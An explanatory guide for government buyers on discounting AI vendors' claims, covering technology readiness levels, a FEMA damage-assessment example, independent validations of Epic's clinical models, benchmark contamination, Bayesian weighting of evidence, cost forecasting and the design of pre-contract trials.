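| 4 | A stand-alone prototype that solves an artificial full-scale problem or processes fully representative data | Scores on a full set of past hurricane photographs, checked against inspectors' findings |
| 5 | A diagram of the surrounding system with its performance requirements, a plan for a simulation laboratory, version control, and a list of off-the-shelf parts | Results from a simulated copy of the agency's photograph feed, and the name of any outside model inside the product |
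| 6 | Laboratory results from a near-final package, including its data and security connections, with an analysis of how the laboratory differs from the real setting | Scores on photographs from the agency's own recent storms, with analysts at the controls |
| 7 | Measurements against the requirements in the real setting | Scores from a live storm, against the thresholds in the restated claim |
| 8 | Published documentation, a schedule for updates, and measured spare capacity | Scores for the final version across every kind of region, storm and home in the claim |
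| 9 | Production records that confirm success in operation | Reports from several storms that compare the software's marks with what inspectors found |

At TRL 8, the evidence GAO lists for software mostly shows how well the vendor manages its product, and a vendor could supply all of it for a model that performs badly. The hardware entry for the same level is stricter and requires test results from the final version across the expected range of conditions. AI buyers need those results, so the right-hand column follows the hardware entry.

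The team can also decline to assign a level if the test was too unlike the real job or the results were inconclusive. GAO says this is unusual, but it is likely to be more common with AI vendors, who often publish scores without the test cases.

The report gives each technology's level and cites the evidence for it, down to the chapter or page. The programme manager responds in writing, and anyone who disagrees must also provide evidence. The full process can take several weeks for a complex system. GAO allows a lighter version, built mainly on the third and fifth steps, for managers who only want to check progress between decisions. An agency trying out a cheap subscription could reasonably start with the lighter version, but GAO wants all the steps completed before a large commitment.

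The last step is to act on the result. An immature technology needs a backup or a plan to mature it, and the programme should also revise its risk, cost and schedule estimates. GAO calls it unacceptable to find that a technology is immature and then assume it will mature on time anyway. The Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft entered development with four critical technologies, none of them mature, but the programme had named a mature backup for each. When a 2006 assessment confirmed that the technologies were immature, the programme changed all four. The backups gave the Navy another way to get an aircraft that met its minimum requirements, though the contract still grew by $1.2 billion and the contractors expected a delay of seven to 14 months.

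### Why the scale fits AI badly

Readiness levels work best for a part that behaves in use much as it did in the test. Engineers who test a beam at ten and twenty tonnes can be fairly sure how it will behave at fifteen. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the Pentagon's developmental testing office, explains why this reasoning fails for machine learning. These systems often react chaotically to small changes in their input, and there is no underlying theory that would let testers predict results between the cases they tried. A good result in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how the system will perform in another.

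For AI, the most important part of the environment is the mix of cases. GAO's guide tells assessors to describe the data environment, but it lists only formats, structures, speeds and delays. An assessor could tick off every item without asking whether the cases resemble the ones the model learned from. If they don't, the software can connect perfectly to the agency's systems and still give wrong answers. This is why a chatbot can drop several readiness levels when it moves from a bank's call centre to a government boiler room. An AI product changes environment with almost every new customer, while hardware does so only occasionally.

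Updates can also make a readiness rating out of date, because the product in use may no longer be the one that was rated. GAO's experts estimate that a rating stays useful for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes. By that estimate, an agency that renews a contract each year based on its original assessment is relying on an outdated rating.

General-purpose models have no single task to rate. One question GAO's experts suggest for software is how well defined the intended application is, and a chatbot that answers anything has no defined application. The practical solution is to pick the few tasks where a wrong answer would harm the agency, restate a claim for each, and treat everything else as unrated.

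Each level also covers only one technology, although systems often fail at the connections between technologies. In 2006 researchers at Stevens Institute of Technology proposed a separate scale for these connections and a way to combine it with TRLs into a score for the whole system. GAO says some programmes have used the method successfully, but it has a much shorter history than readiness assessments. A small AI buyer can get much of the benefit by adding the main connections to its list of critical technologies. For the damage software, these are the link to the agency's records and the supply of photographs, since a model that needs pictures within three days is no use if the aircraft take five to deliver them.

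Some criticisms of the scale are not specific to AI. GAO warns that the steps between levels are unequal, so a technology at TRL 6 is not two-thirds of the way to TRL 9. Moving from 6 to 7 can take far more work than moving from 3 to 4. According to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), a Pentagon office working on technology transition had concluded by the end of 2022 that readiness levels missed much of what decides whether a technology gets used. A technology could score highly and still match no funded requirement, or prove impractical for people in the field. The framework that the office developed with MITRE therefore also covers whether procurement partners have committed and whether users are willing and able to adopt the technology. In August 2025 the Pentagon adopted a separate scale for how ready a technology is for the people who will use it (Department of Defense, *DoD Adopts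 Standard for Human Readiness Levels*, 2025).

These objections are fair, but they mostly show that a buyer needs information besides the readiness level. The veterans' survey software could have reached TRL 9 and still not been worth its price. The objections specific to AI are more serious, because they mean the level itself can be wrong for the buyer who relies on it.

### Readiness levels for machine learning

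*Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to fix this. Its scale runs from 0 to 9, and a project has to pass a review to leave each level.

Levels 0 to 2 are research, in which a team works out the mathematics, runs small experiments on sample data, and then tests the idea on simulated data. Only other researchers review this work. At Level 3 the team rewrites its code to a proper standard, and engineers join the review. Level 4 is a proof of concept on real data from the intended use, and the reviewers check data quality, privacy and security.

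Level 5 is the handover from researchers to a product team. Lavin and colleagues think it should be hard to pass because the organisation is committing real resources, and they say many projects skip it. At Level 6 the team builds the product and checks how the model performs when the data in use differ from the data in development. At Level 7 it connects the product to existing systems and sets aside a fixed "golden dataset" for scoring every later version of the model. Level 8 includes a period in "shadow mode", when the model runs on live data but nobody acts on its outputs. Representatives of everyone with a stake in the product then review every requirement before deciding whether to launch. At Level 9 the product is in use, with constant monitoring and regular reviews.

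The most useful feature for a buyer is that projects are supposed to move back down. Lavin and colleagues call these moves "switchbacks". Some happen because the team discovers a problem or reviewers send the project back. Others are planned, such as a return from Level 9 to Level 4 to bring in new research or lessons from the field. Any change to a component of a system already in use must send it back to Level 7 or lower. If a buyer adopts that rule, a new model version automatically loses its top rating, and the vendor has to earn it again.

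Each project also has a short document called a TRL Card. The published example is for software that helps specialists examine brain tissue for cancer. The card reports accuracy above 97% on the five main types of brain cancer, but it puts the software at Level 4. It also warns that a change of imaging source would mean retraining the whole model, and it assumes that the images in use come from exactly the same sensors as the training images. An agency could reasonably ask any AI vendor for a card like this.

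Lavin and colleagues call their approach proven, but their evidence is a set of their own projects, described by the people who ran them. They don't compare these with similar projects that didn't use the levels. One project does support rating a system together with its setting. When a tool for spotting manufacturing defects moved from one site to another, the change in data significantly upset its balance between false alarms and missed defects, and the team had to add a check for this to its routine tests.

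The framework is also written for people who are building a system and can see inside it, but a buyer of a chatbot subscription sees almost nothing below Level 7. Its level numbers don't match the defence scale. A machine-learning project needs real data from the intended use to pass Level 4, while GAO accepts an artificial problem at TRL 4. Level 7 covers connecting the product to other systems, and TRL 7 covers a trial in the real setting. A buyer who hears "we're at level 7" should ask which scale the vendor means.

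Defence bodies have been slower to settle on a scale for AI. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) argue that current assessments miss factors specific to AI. They propose a framework for rating the reliability, safety and combat suitability of AI components in military systems, and they think existing testing tools are good enough to start using it soon. The US Department of Defense has published a *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), but its testing office says that formally approved policy is not yet available.

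MITRE's framework ran into trouble with software too. A team building a software-heavy product complained that the framework's manufacturing readiness scale didn't suit the way programmers now work, in short cycles with frequent releases. Defense Acquisition Magazine reported that extensions to cover software would be complete by fall 2025, but the software scale still hadn't appeared by June 2026.

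Until an official readiness scale for AI exists, a civilian agency can use GAO's readiness levels and the evidence that goes with them, and add the rule from Lavin and colleagues that an update returns the system to a lower level.

### Rating FEMA's damage-assessment tool

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a real version of the damage software, which analysed aerial images to assess structural damage after natural disasters. FEMA officials told GAO that the model struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, and that they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They passed these comments to the vendor but did not document them.

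GAO did not assign the tool any readiness levels. The levels below are illustrative, and each is about the highest that the officials' account supports. They assume that the tool had three critical elements and that FEMA's staff had measured its damage ratings against their requirements in at least one real disaster.

| | Region like the training images | Region unlike them |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to FEMA's systems and image supply | 7 | 7 |
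| Damage rating | 7 | 5 |
| Dwelling type | 4 | 4 |
| **Job A: send inspectors to the worst-hit areas** | **7** | **5** |
| **Job B: count damaged homes by type of dwelling** | **4** | **4** |

The damage claim can't be rated above TRL 7 even in a familiar region, because TRL 9 requires records that confirm success in operation, and FEMA did not record the problems it found. In an unfamiliar region, the evidence from elsewhere is only a stand-in for the real setting. TRL 6 requires an analysis of how the test conditions differ from the real ones, and FEMA's officials expected trouble but apparently didn't measure it, so the rating drops to 5. The dwelling-type claim is rated 4 because the model struggled with dwelling types in practice, so at best it has succeeded only on the vendor's own data.

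In the two bottom rows, the system and its setting are scored as a pair, and the pair gets the lowest level among the critical technologies the job needs. GAO and Lavin and colleagues both use the lowest score. Averaging would be much more favorable to the vendor. In a familiar region, the three elements needed for Job B average exactly 6, which would meet the Pentagon's standard for starting product development, even though the tool can't reliably do the one thing that distinguishes Job B from Job A.

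FEMA kept the vendor on for another 12 months. Even a rating with the longest shelf life that GAO's experts allow would have expired halfway through. Nobody had documented the problems, so other FEMA staff using the same contract could have sent the tool to a new region without knowing that its accuracy was likely to fall there. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, told GAO in February 2026 that FEMA had retired the tool. GAO does not give the reason, so the case doesn't show that low readiness ended the project.

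The table also leaves out a data rights problem that no readiness level would have shown. When FEMA awarded the contract, it hadn't secured the rights it needed to share the tool's results with other federal agencies or with the states.

Under the lowest-score rule, one weak part lowers the score of a system that mostly works, but the agency can often raise the score by changing the job. If FEMA had used the tool only to direct inspectors, and had the inspectors identify the dwelling types, the rating in a familiar region would have been 7 instead of 4, with no change to the software. For an unfamiliar region, it could have tested the tool on old photographs from there before a hurricane.

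Anyone can get a higher score under this rule by leaving the weakest part off the list of critical technologies, and the Navy's submarine assessment shows that even very large programmes omit parts from the list. A reviewer with only an hour for an assessment should use it to check whether anything left off the list is needed for the job in the restated claim.

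## Estimating the discount in numbers

After an agency has restated a claim and given it a readiness level, it still has to decide how much of the claim to believe. It needs a number for its budget or staffing plan. Buyers often use one overall figure, such as "we're 60% confident in this vendor", which mixes up three discounts: on the chance that the system will work by the promised date, on its performance in the buyer's setting, and on its cost and duration.

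Suppose the agency gives the damage-software vendor's flood feature a 50% chance of arriving by the promised date of 1 June, expects it to find 80% of badly flooded homes instead of the promised 90%, and sets aside $1.4 million for work that the vendor priced at $1 million. Emergency planners need the 50%, because they have to keep enough inspectors for a season without the feature. Whoever schedules the follow-up visits needs the 80%, and the finance office needs the $1.4 million. Multiplying 50% by 80% gives 40%, which is not a possible outcome, because on 1 June the agency will have either a tool that finds about 80% of the homes or no tool.

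### Sellers' figures and independent figures

The best guide to the performance discount is how earlier claims turned out. Most AI products have no published independent figure to compare with the seller's, but hospitals have produced a good collection of such figures for one vendor, Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to about 41% of the US inpatient market.

In 2018 Epic released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model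 on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model flagged nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of them had sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. That method credits the model with detecting sepsis that doctors have already spotted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. A restated claim with the "measure" field filled in would have shown this difference to the hundreds of hospitals that had installed the model.

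Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients, and reported 0.83 to 0.86 for it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems after tuning and got 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, so this time the claim held up. The tool was still hard to use, because at a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The test also followed Epic's advice to leave out early scores for patients without a blood count, which removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. More than 100 health organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan result.

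Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, gathered 22 outside studies of Epic's models, covering over 2.3 million patients. A coin toss scores 0.5, so the last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the share of Epic's score above 0.5 that disappeared in independent tests.

| Epic model | Epic's figure | Independent figure | Share of claimed skill lost |
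|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) | 3% |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 3% |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 13% |
| Death within a year or so | 0.89 | 0.76 | 33% |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 49% (from the midpoint) |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 56% |

Two of these models performed almost exactly as Epic claimed, and two lost about half their claimed skill. All six came from Epic, so a buyer who trusted or distrusted the company as a whole would have been badly wrong about some of them. Results also varied a lot between buyers. In one network of nine hospitals, the first sepsis model scored from 0.54 to 0.72. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for all outside results on that model, from worse than chance to the top of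 Epic's claimed range. Patel and colleagues warn that hospitals with disappointing results may be less likely to publish them, in which case the true gaps are wider.

Figures outside medicine are scarcer and come mostly from disputes. Workado, a marketing-software company, sold a tool that it said could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether AI had written a text. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on abstracts of academic papers. The 98.3% was its accuracy on academic text. On other kinds of text, which Workado's customers mostly had, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%. That is about 15 times as many mistakes. The students had published both results, so a buyer could have worked out the discount by reading them.

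Independent figures also need restating. An FTC press release put the tool's accuracy on general text at 53%. The complaint shows that 53.2% was the share of AI-written texts the tool caught, a different measure that is less useful to someone worried about false accusations.

Evolv, which sells walk-through weapons scanners, advertised a score of 2.84 out of 3 from a sports-security research centre that it called a "trusted, fully independent third party". IPVM, a trade publication on security equipment, reports in *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* that Evolv had paid the centre. IPVM and S.T.O.P., a campaign group that opposes surveillance, also watched the scanners at New York venues. S.T.O.P.'s *Stand By Me* reports that the scanners flagged one visitor in four as armed, though none of the visitors was. Both observers are critics of the industry, and they counted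 false alarms but not missed weapons.

The FTC sued Evolv in 2024 over its performance claims. Army Times' *VA hospitals pay for AI weapons scanners testers say are error prone* (2025) found that the company had released no independent tests nearly a year later. Schools are in a similar position with cameras that look for guns. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) describes limited data and many false positives. Without an independent figure, an agency can't calculate a discount from the product's own history and has to rely on comparable products and its own trial.

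Regulators pursue the worst cases, so Workado and Evolv show how large the gap can get. The Epic collection is probably a better guide to the typical gap, though it covers only one kind of product.

### Why benchmark scores run high

Companies that sell language models mostly quote benchmarks, which are public sets of test questions with automatic scoring. One of the best known is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from an earlier set and remove the faulty ones. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software work.

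One reason was that models had seen some of the questions in training. If a model has seen a share *s* of the questions, and gets all of those and a share *p* of the rest right, it scores *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*. A model that can solve 75% of new tasks and has seen 20% of the benchmark scores 80%. The buyer's tasks are all new, so the model solves 75% of them.

OpenAI had one of its models question three others (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) to test whether they had memorized tasks from the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original fix, or word-for-word details of the problem, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did this from a task's ID number alone. OpenAI didn't estimate what share of the benchmark each model had seen, so nobody can use the formula above to correct the published scores.

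Faulty tests were the other reason. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, for instance by requiring a function name that the task never mentioned. Such a test normally lowers scores, but a model trained on the answer can supply the name and pass where a better programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which are worth about six points on the benchmark. In one of them, its reasoning referred to the software's release notes for a detail that the task left out.

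If a model that hasn't seen the answers can't solve the 82 flawed tasks, it can't score much above 84%. The best models had already scored 80.9%. A buyer comparing two products at that level would have learned very little from a gap of two or three points.

Even a benchmark free of memorised answers would differ from the job. Every SWE-bench task comes from one of 12 public software projects written in Python and asks for a change that passes a fixed set of tests. An agency that wants help with its thirty-year-old payroll system has private code, perhaps in another language, and nobody has written the tests. OpenAI now recommends a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers. That set is partly public too, so models may well memorise more of its answers over time. A benchmark can help an agency decide which products to try, since a model that does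 very badly on one is unlikely to do well at a harder version of the same work. But it's a poor estimate of how often the product will be right in the agency's own office.

### Combining the evidence

An agency may have a seller's figure, some knowledge of comparable products and the results of its own small trial, and these usually differ. The following illustrative example shows how to combine them into one estimate for a tool that sorts incoming letters by subject and gets each one either right or wrong.

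The agency starts with what it would believe if it had never heard of this vendor. Comparable products sort about 80% of letters correctly, and most fall within nine points of that. The agency can express this belief as a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. The distribution's two numbers act like counts of successes and failures, so Beta(16,4) gives this belief the weight of only 20 test letters, 16 sorted correctly and 4 wrongly. Its mean is 80% and its standard deviation is about nine points, which matches the record of comparable products.

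The agency combines new evidence with old by adding the new successes and failures to the earlier ones. The vendor reports 950 right out of 1,000. In the agency's own trial, on letters the vendor has never seen, the system gets 82 out of 100 right.

| Evidence | Vendor's cases counted in full | Each vendor case counted as one fiftieth |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable products | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Vendor's report | 950 of 1,000 | 19 of 20 |
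| Agency's trial | 82 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Total | 1,048 of 1,120 | 117 of 140 |
| **Estimate** | **94%** | **84%** |

In the left-hand column, the vendor's report dominates the estimate because it has the most cases. The estimate is also far too confident, putting the true rate almost certainly between 92% and 95%. If that were right, the agency would have had less than one chance in 10,000 of seeing 82 or fewer correct letters in its trial. The calculation went wrong because it treated the vendor's letters and the agency's letters as if they came from the same pool. The vendor's thousand letters are good evidence of how the system handles letters like those, but only weak evidence of how it handles the agency's.

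If each vendor case counts as one fiftieth of a case, the vendor's report is worth 20 cases, the same as the comparable products. The estimate is then 84%, with about nine chances in ten that the true rate lies between 78% and 88%. If the agency had ignored the vendor, its estimate would have been 98 out of 120, or 82%, so the claim raises the estimate by only two points. The discount is 11 points, from the claimed 95% to the estimated 84%. At the estimated rate, 16 letters in every hundred are wrong instead of five, and the agency needs three times as many staff hours to correct them.

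### Setting the weight from the record

A weight of one fiftieth looks arbitrary, and an agency that picks the weight by intuition can get almost any answer between 82% and 94%. It should base the weight on how much sellers' figures have typically differed from independent ones.

Suppose the typical gap is nine points. If the true rate is around 80%, a trial of 20 letters would typically miss it by about nine points too, just by chance, so the seller's figure is about as informative as 20 of the agency's own cases. In general, a figure with a typical gap of *g* is about as informative as *p*(1 − *p*)/*g*² cases, where *p* is the success rate. With *p* at 0.8 and *g* at 0.09, that comes to 20. The table applies the formula to the letter-sorting example.

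| Typical gap between sellers' and independent figures | What the vendor's report is worth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 178 cases | 90% |
| 5 points | 64 cases | 86% |
| 9 points | 20 cases | 84% |
| 15 points | 7 cases | 82% |

The six Epic models give a rough starting point. Their typical gap, calculated as the square root of the average squared gap, is about ten points, which would make a seller's report worth 16 cases. This estimate is only approximate because it applies gaps in AUROC to accuracy, which is a different measure. The gaps also compare Epic's figures with averages over many hospitals, and a single buyer may be far from the average, so 16 is more likely too high than too low. For the second sepsis model, which the hospitals had tuned on their own patients, the typical gap was about five points, and most of the gaps were in the buyers' favour. If a vendor tunes its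 product on the agency's data before quoting a figure, that figure deserves roughly three or four times the weight.

The formula sets one weight for the vendor's report as a whole, rather than counting a fixed fraction of its cases. If the vendor had tested 10,000 letters instead of 1,000, its report would still be worth about 20 cases, because the extra letters would have come from the same unrepresentative set. An agency that kept using one fiftieth would count 200 cases, twice as many as in its own trial.

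When sellers' figures are consistently too high, the agency can also subtract the average overstatement before weighting the report. Lowering the vendor's 95% to 87% would bring the estimate from 84% to 82%. The correction is small here because the estimate depends mostly on the trial, and it matters much more to an agency that hasn't run one. Without the trial, the estimate would be 88%.

Officials can avoid some argument by first working out the rate at which their decision would change. The UK government's manual for judging spending proposals calls this the switching value. If the letter-sorting tool is worth buying at any rate above 75%, every row in the table supports buying it, and officials don't need to agree on the weight. If the tool only pays for itself above 85%, the decision depends on the weight, and testing a few hundred more letters will probably cost less than another month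 of discussion.

### Cost and time

An agency can test performance in a trial, but it has to estimate the cost of a two-year project from what similar projects cost. Reference-class forecasting is based on this idea. The forecaster collects past projects that looked like this one when somebody committed to them, works out how far each result was from its forecast, and applies the same spread of errors to the new forecast.

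In an invented example, an agency finds ten earlier software projects whose final costs were 0.95, 1.0, 1.05, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.45, 1.7, 2.2 and 3.5 times the original estimates. A vendor now bids $2 million. The median is 1.25, so the project is as likely as not to cost more than $2.5 million. The average is about 1.55, or $3.1 million, because the two largest overruns pull it up. Nine of the ten projects cost no more than 2.2 times their estimates, so the P90, the cost that nine out of ten similar projects would stay within, is $4.4 million. The average is the right figure to compare with the tool's benefits, while the P90 is a better guide to whether the agency could survive the purchase going badly. Abandoned projects belong on the list too, although their records are the hardest to find, because leaving them out makes every figure look better.

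The UK government's *Green Book (2026)*, which is binding on departments proposing significant spending, similarly requires officials to correct explicitly for "optimism bias" at the outset by raising their estimates of cost and duration and lowering their estimates of benefits. They should base the size of the correction on their department's own past forecasting errors on similar projects, or on those of similar bodies. Departments without such records can use the generic percentages in HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*.

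| Type of project | Added to capital cost | Added to duration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2% to 24% | 1% to 4% |
| Equipment and development, which includes software | 10% to 200% | 10% to 54% |

An appraiser starts from the upper figure and lowers it as the project deals with the causes of overruns. For a $2 million, 12-month software contract, the starting estimates are $6 million and about 18 months. The percentages come from a 2002 study by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald and are not specific to AI, but they are still a better starting point than the vendor's bid. The range for software is so wide that the reasons for moving down it matter more than the range itself.

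Readiness levels ought to help narrow the range, but the published evidence linking them to overruns is thin. The defence audits found that costs grew about 30 percentage points more in weapons programmes that started with immature technology than in those that started with mature technology. Metcalf, Schendt and Vera (2022) studied schedules in more detail in *Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons*. They recorded when each of about 400 warhead components reached each readiness level, then calculated the average and standard deviation of the time taken for each step. To forecast the time from any level to TRL 8, they added up the averages for the remaining steps, and they estimated the uncertainty by taking the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. Components that started at lower levels took longer, and their finishing dates were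 harder to predict.

An agency can use the same method to discount a promised date. Suppose a vendor's feature has two steps left. Past features took an average of four months to complete the first step, with a standard deviation of two, and five months to complete the second, with a standard deviation of three. Together the steps should take nine months, with a standard deviation of 3.6. If the vendor promised the feature in seven months, it has about a 29% chance of delivering on time. The agency can use the nine months for its schedule and the 29% to decide whether it needs a fallback.

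Metcalf and colleagues say their data skew towards short development times, because most of them come from components that succeeded. Adding the squares also assumes that delays in the two steps are unrelated, which is doubtful, so real dates are probably even more spread out. The same exercise failed when they tried it with a separate scale for manufacturing readiness, because production sites had often raised those scores to match the programme's calendar, whether or not anyone could make the component. Readiness levels would lose their value in the same way if a vendor raised them to match contract dates.

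For a commercial AI product, the vendor's own announcements may be a simpler reference class. If the vendor delivered 6 of its last 15 dated promises on time, 40% is a sensible first guess for the chance that it will deliver the next one on time. The agency should count a feature as delivered only when it did what the announcement described, since vendors often release an early version on the promised day. An agency's internal risk ratings are a weaker source. GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2026) found that selected agencies didn't fully consider the risks when they rated their own technology investments.

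### Objections to discounting

Flat discounts are unfair to honest sellers. If a buyer subtracts ten points from every claim, a seller that measured 85% and says so ends up at 75%, while a competitor that measured 85% but claims 95% ends up at the correct 85%. After a few rounds, every seller adds ten points, and the buyer has to subtract twenty.

Weighting claims by evidence removes most of the benefit of inflating them. In the letter-sorting example, a seller that inflated its figure from 84% to 95% would raise the agency's estimate by less than two points. The agency can then lower the discount for sellers that offer something it can check. Suppose an honest seller reports 85% and hands over 200 scored letters from a similar agency. If the agency checks them and counts each one as half a case, the estimate comes to 83.2%. A seller that claims 95% without evidence might warrant the 15-point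 gap in the bottom row of the weights table, which would bring the estimate to 82.4%. The honest seller gets the higher estimate, and the agency can be more confident in it.

The evidence has to be about the product, because the vendor's reputation is a poor substitute. Epic's models all came from the same vendor, but their gaps ranged from one point to fifteen. Rewarding reputation would also shut out new companies. A vendor's failure to answer is also evidence. *Rules Of The Road*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, advises buyers to ask whether anyone has independently audited an accuracy claim, and to treat a refusal or a vague reply as a material risk.

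Reference classes for new AI are small, and it is debatable which products belong in them. This matters little if the agency has run a trial. If it gives the comparable products the weight of five cases instead of 20, the estimate for the letter-sorting tool stays at 84%. If it also thinks that those products achieve only 60%, the estimate falls to 83%. Without a trial, the same cut from 20 cases to five raises the estimate from 88% to 92%, because little evidence is left to balance the vendor's report. A trial is therefore more useful when the reference class is small.

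The objection is stronger for costs and dates, where no trial can help. The agency can use a broader class, such as all its software projects of similar size, and accept a wider range. A class of older projects may also be too pessimistic for a technology that is improving quickly. For example, the first sepsis model's record would have been a poor guide to the second model.

It's also easy to count the same doubt twice. Suppose an analyst has already lowered a claim from 95% to 84%. The programme manager, who remembers a bad purchase, takes off another ten points, and a reviewer who notices the low readiness level takes off ten more. The agency now plans on 64% and turns down a tool that would have paid for itself at 80%. Auditors are unlikely to find the mistake, because the agency bought nothing.

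To avoid counting a doubt twice, an agency should write it next to the one number it changes. The trial has already measured the effect of the agency's letters being unlike the vendor's, so nobody should subtract it again. Doubt about whether the vendor can finish the work should lower the estimated chance of meeting the date. The UK government has a similar rule for costs, under which officials reduce the optimism-bias correction in proportion to the risks they have prevented. Suppose that an agency adds $2 million to a $2 million bid, half of it because nobody knows whether the tool will connect to an old database. It then spends $100,000 on building and testing the connection before signing. If the connection works, the agency should remove the $1 million it added for that risk and plan on $3.1 million, including the cost of the test.

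## Testing before the contract is signed

In the letter-sorting example, the agency's own trial of 100 letters changed the estimate far more than the vendor's 1,000 did. The trial deserves that weight only if the agency ran it well. Trials are easy to run badly because the vendor knows the product's weak spots, the programme office wants good news, and almost anyone can explain away a poor score after seeing it.

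### Running the trial

The agency should write down its pass marks before anyone sees a result. For a letter-sorting tool that pays for itself above 75% accuracy, it might decide to buy at 80 or more correct out of 100, reject at 70 or fewer, and test another 300 letters if the score falls in between. A tool whose true accuracy is 70% would reach 80 in only about one in 50 trials. The agency should also decide in advance how to count awkward results, such as letters for which the tool gives no answer, because people argue more honestly about such rules before they know whom they help.

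The held-out data should come from the agency's own files, drawn at random from a whole year's post. Old records can contain the answer. A scanned letter may carry the stamp of the department that finally received it, and a tool that reads the stamp will score misleadingly well. Epic's first sepsis model benefited from a similar leak. The filed answers can also be wrong. If clerks misdirected 5% of last year's letters, a perfect tool would score 95%, so two experienced people should independently sort the sample again, and a third should settle their disagreements.

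When a vendor's tool runs on the vendor's own computers, the vendor receives each test letter as the agency uses it, so the letters are hard to keep secret. OMB suggests that agencies consider setting up a test environment on their own networks. Where that isn't practical, the agency can use each batch of letters once and keep the answers to itself. It should also get a written promise that the vendor won't train on the letters. OMB requires contracts to ban vendors from training commercial models on non-public agency data without consent, but a trial before the contract needs its own agreement.

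A random sample consists mostly of easy cases, so the agency should add hard and rare ones, such as handwritten letters, bad scans, letters about two subjects at once, and letters where a mistake would be expensive. It should score these separately. Suppose 2% of the post gives notice of legal action, and the tool gets 84 of 100 ordinary letters right but only 70 of 100 legal notices. Pooling the two gives 77%, which is misleading because legal notices make up half the test but only 2% of the post. Weighting each score by its share of the post gives 83.7% overall, but the legal office also needs to see the 70% score for legal notices.

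Governments should test the tool, competing products and the present method on the same letters. Many offices don't know their own error rate, and they sometimes reject a tool for making mistakes that their staff make more often. Suppose the tool gets 82 of 100 letters right and the clerks get 78, including 10 that only the tool got right and six that only the clerks got right. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the tool about 23% of the time, so the trial hasn't shown that the tool is better. With 400 letters and the same proportions, the split would be 40 to 24, and chance would produce one at least that favourable only about 3% of the time.

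The clerks who will use the tool should operate it during the test, after whatever training the restated claim allows, and the vendor's engineers should not. Someone should log every human intervention, including when a clerk corrects a label, an engineer rewrites the model's instructions overnight, or anyone restarts the system. If 94 letters end up in the right tray but clerks moved 12 of them there, the tool got 82 right. The agency can use the figure of 94 for the tool and the clerks together, as long as it budgets for the clerks.

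Someone other than the vendor or the programme office should mark the answers without knowing which product gave them. If a vendor fixes a fault and asks for a retest, the agency can agree, but it should use new letters and report both scores.

### How much a score can prove

A trial estimates the tool's true rate, the share it would get right over an endless supply of similar letters. A score of 82 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 88%. A tool at either end of that range would produce a score as far off as 82 in only three or four trials out of 100. The table gives this range, called a 95% confidence interval, for larger and smaller trials with the same percentage correct.

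| Letters tested | Correct | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41 | 69% to 90% |
| 100 | 82 | 73% to 88% |
| 400 | 328 | 78% to 85% |
| 1,000 | 820 | 79% to 84% |

Testing four times as many letters roughly halves the range of uncertainty. An agency that needs to know whether the rate is above 75% can't be sure after 100 letters but can after 400. If two people each spend three minutes on a letter to establish the right answer, 400 letters take 40 hours of work in total.

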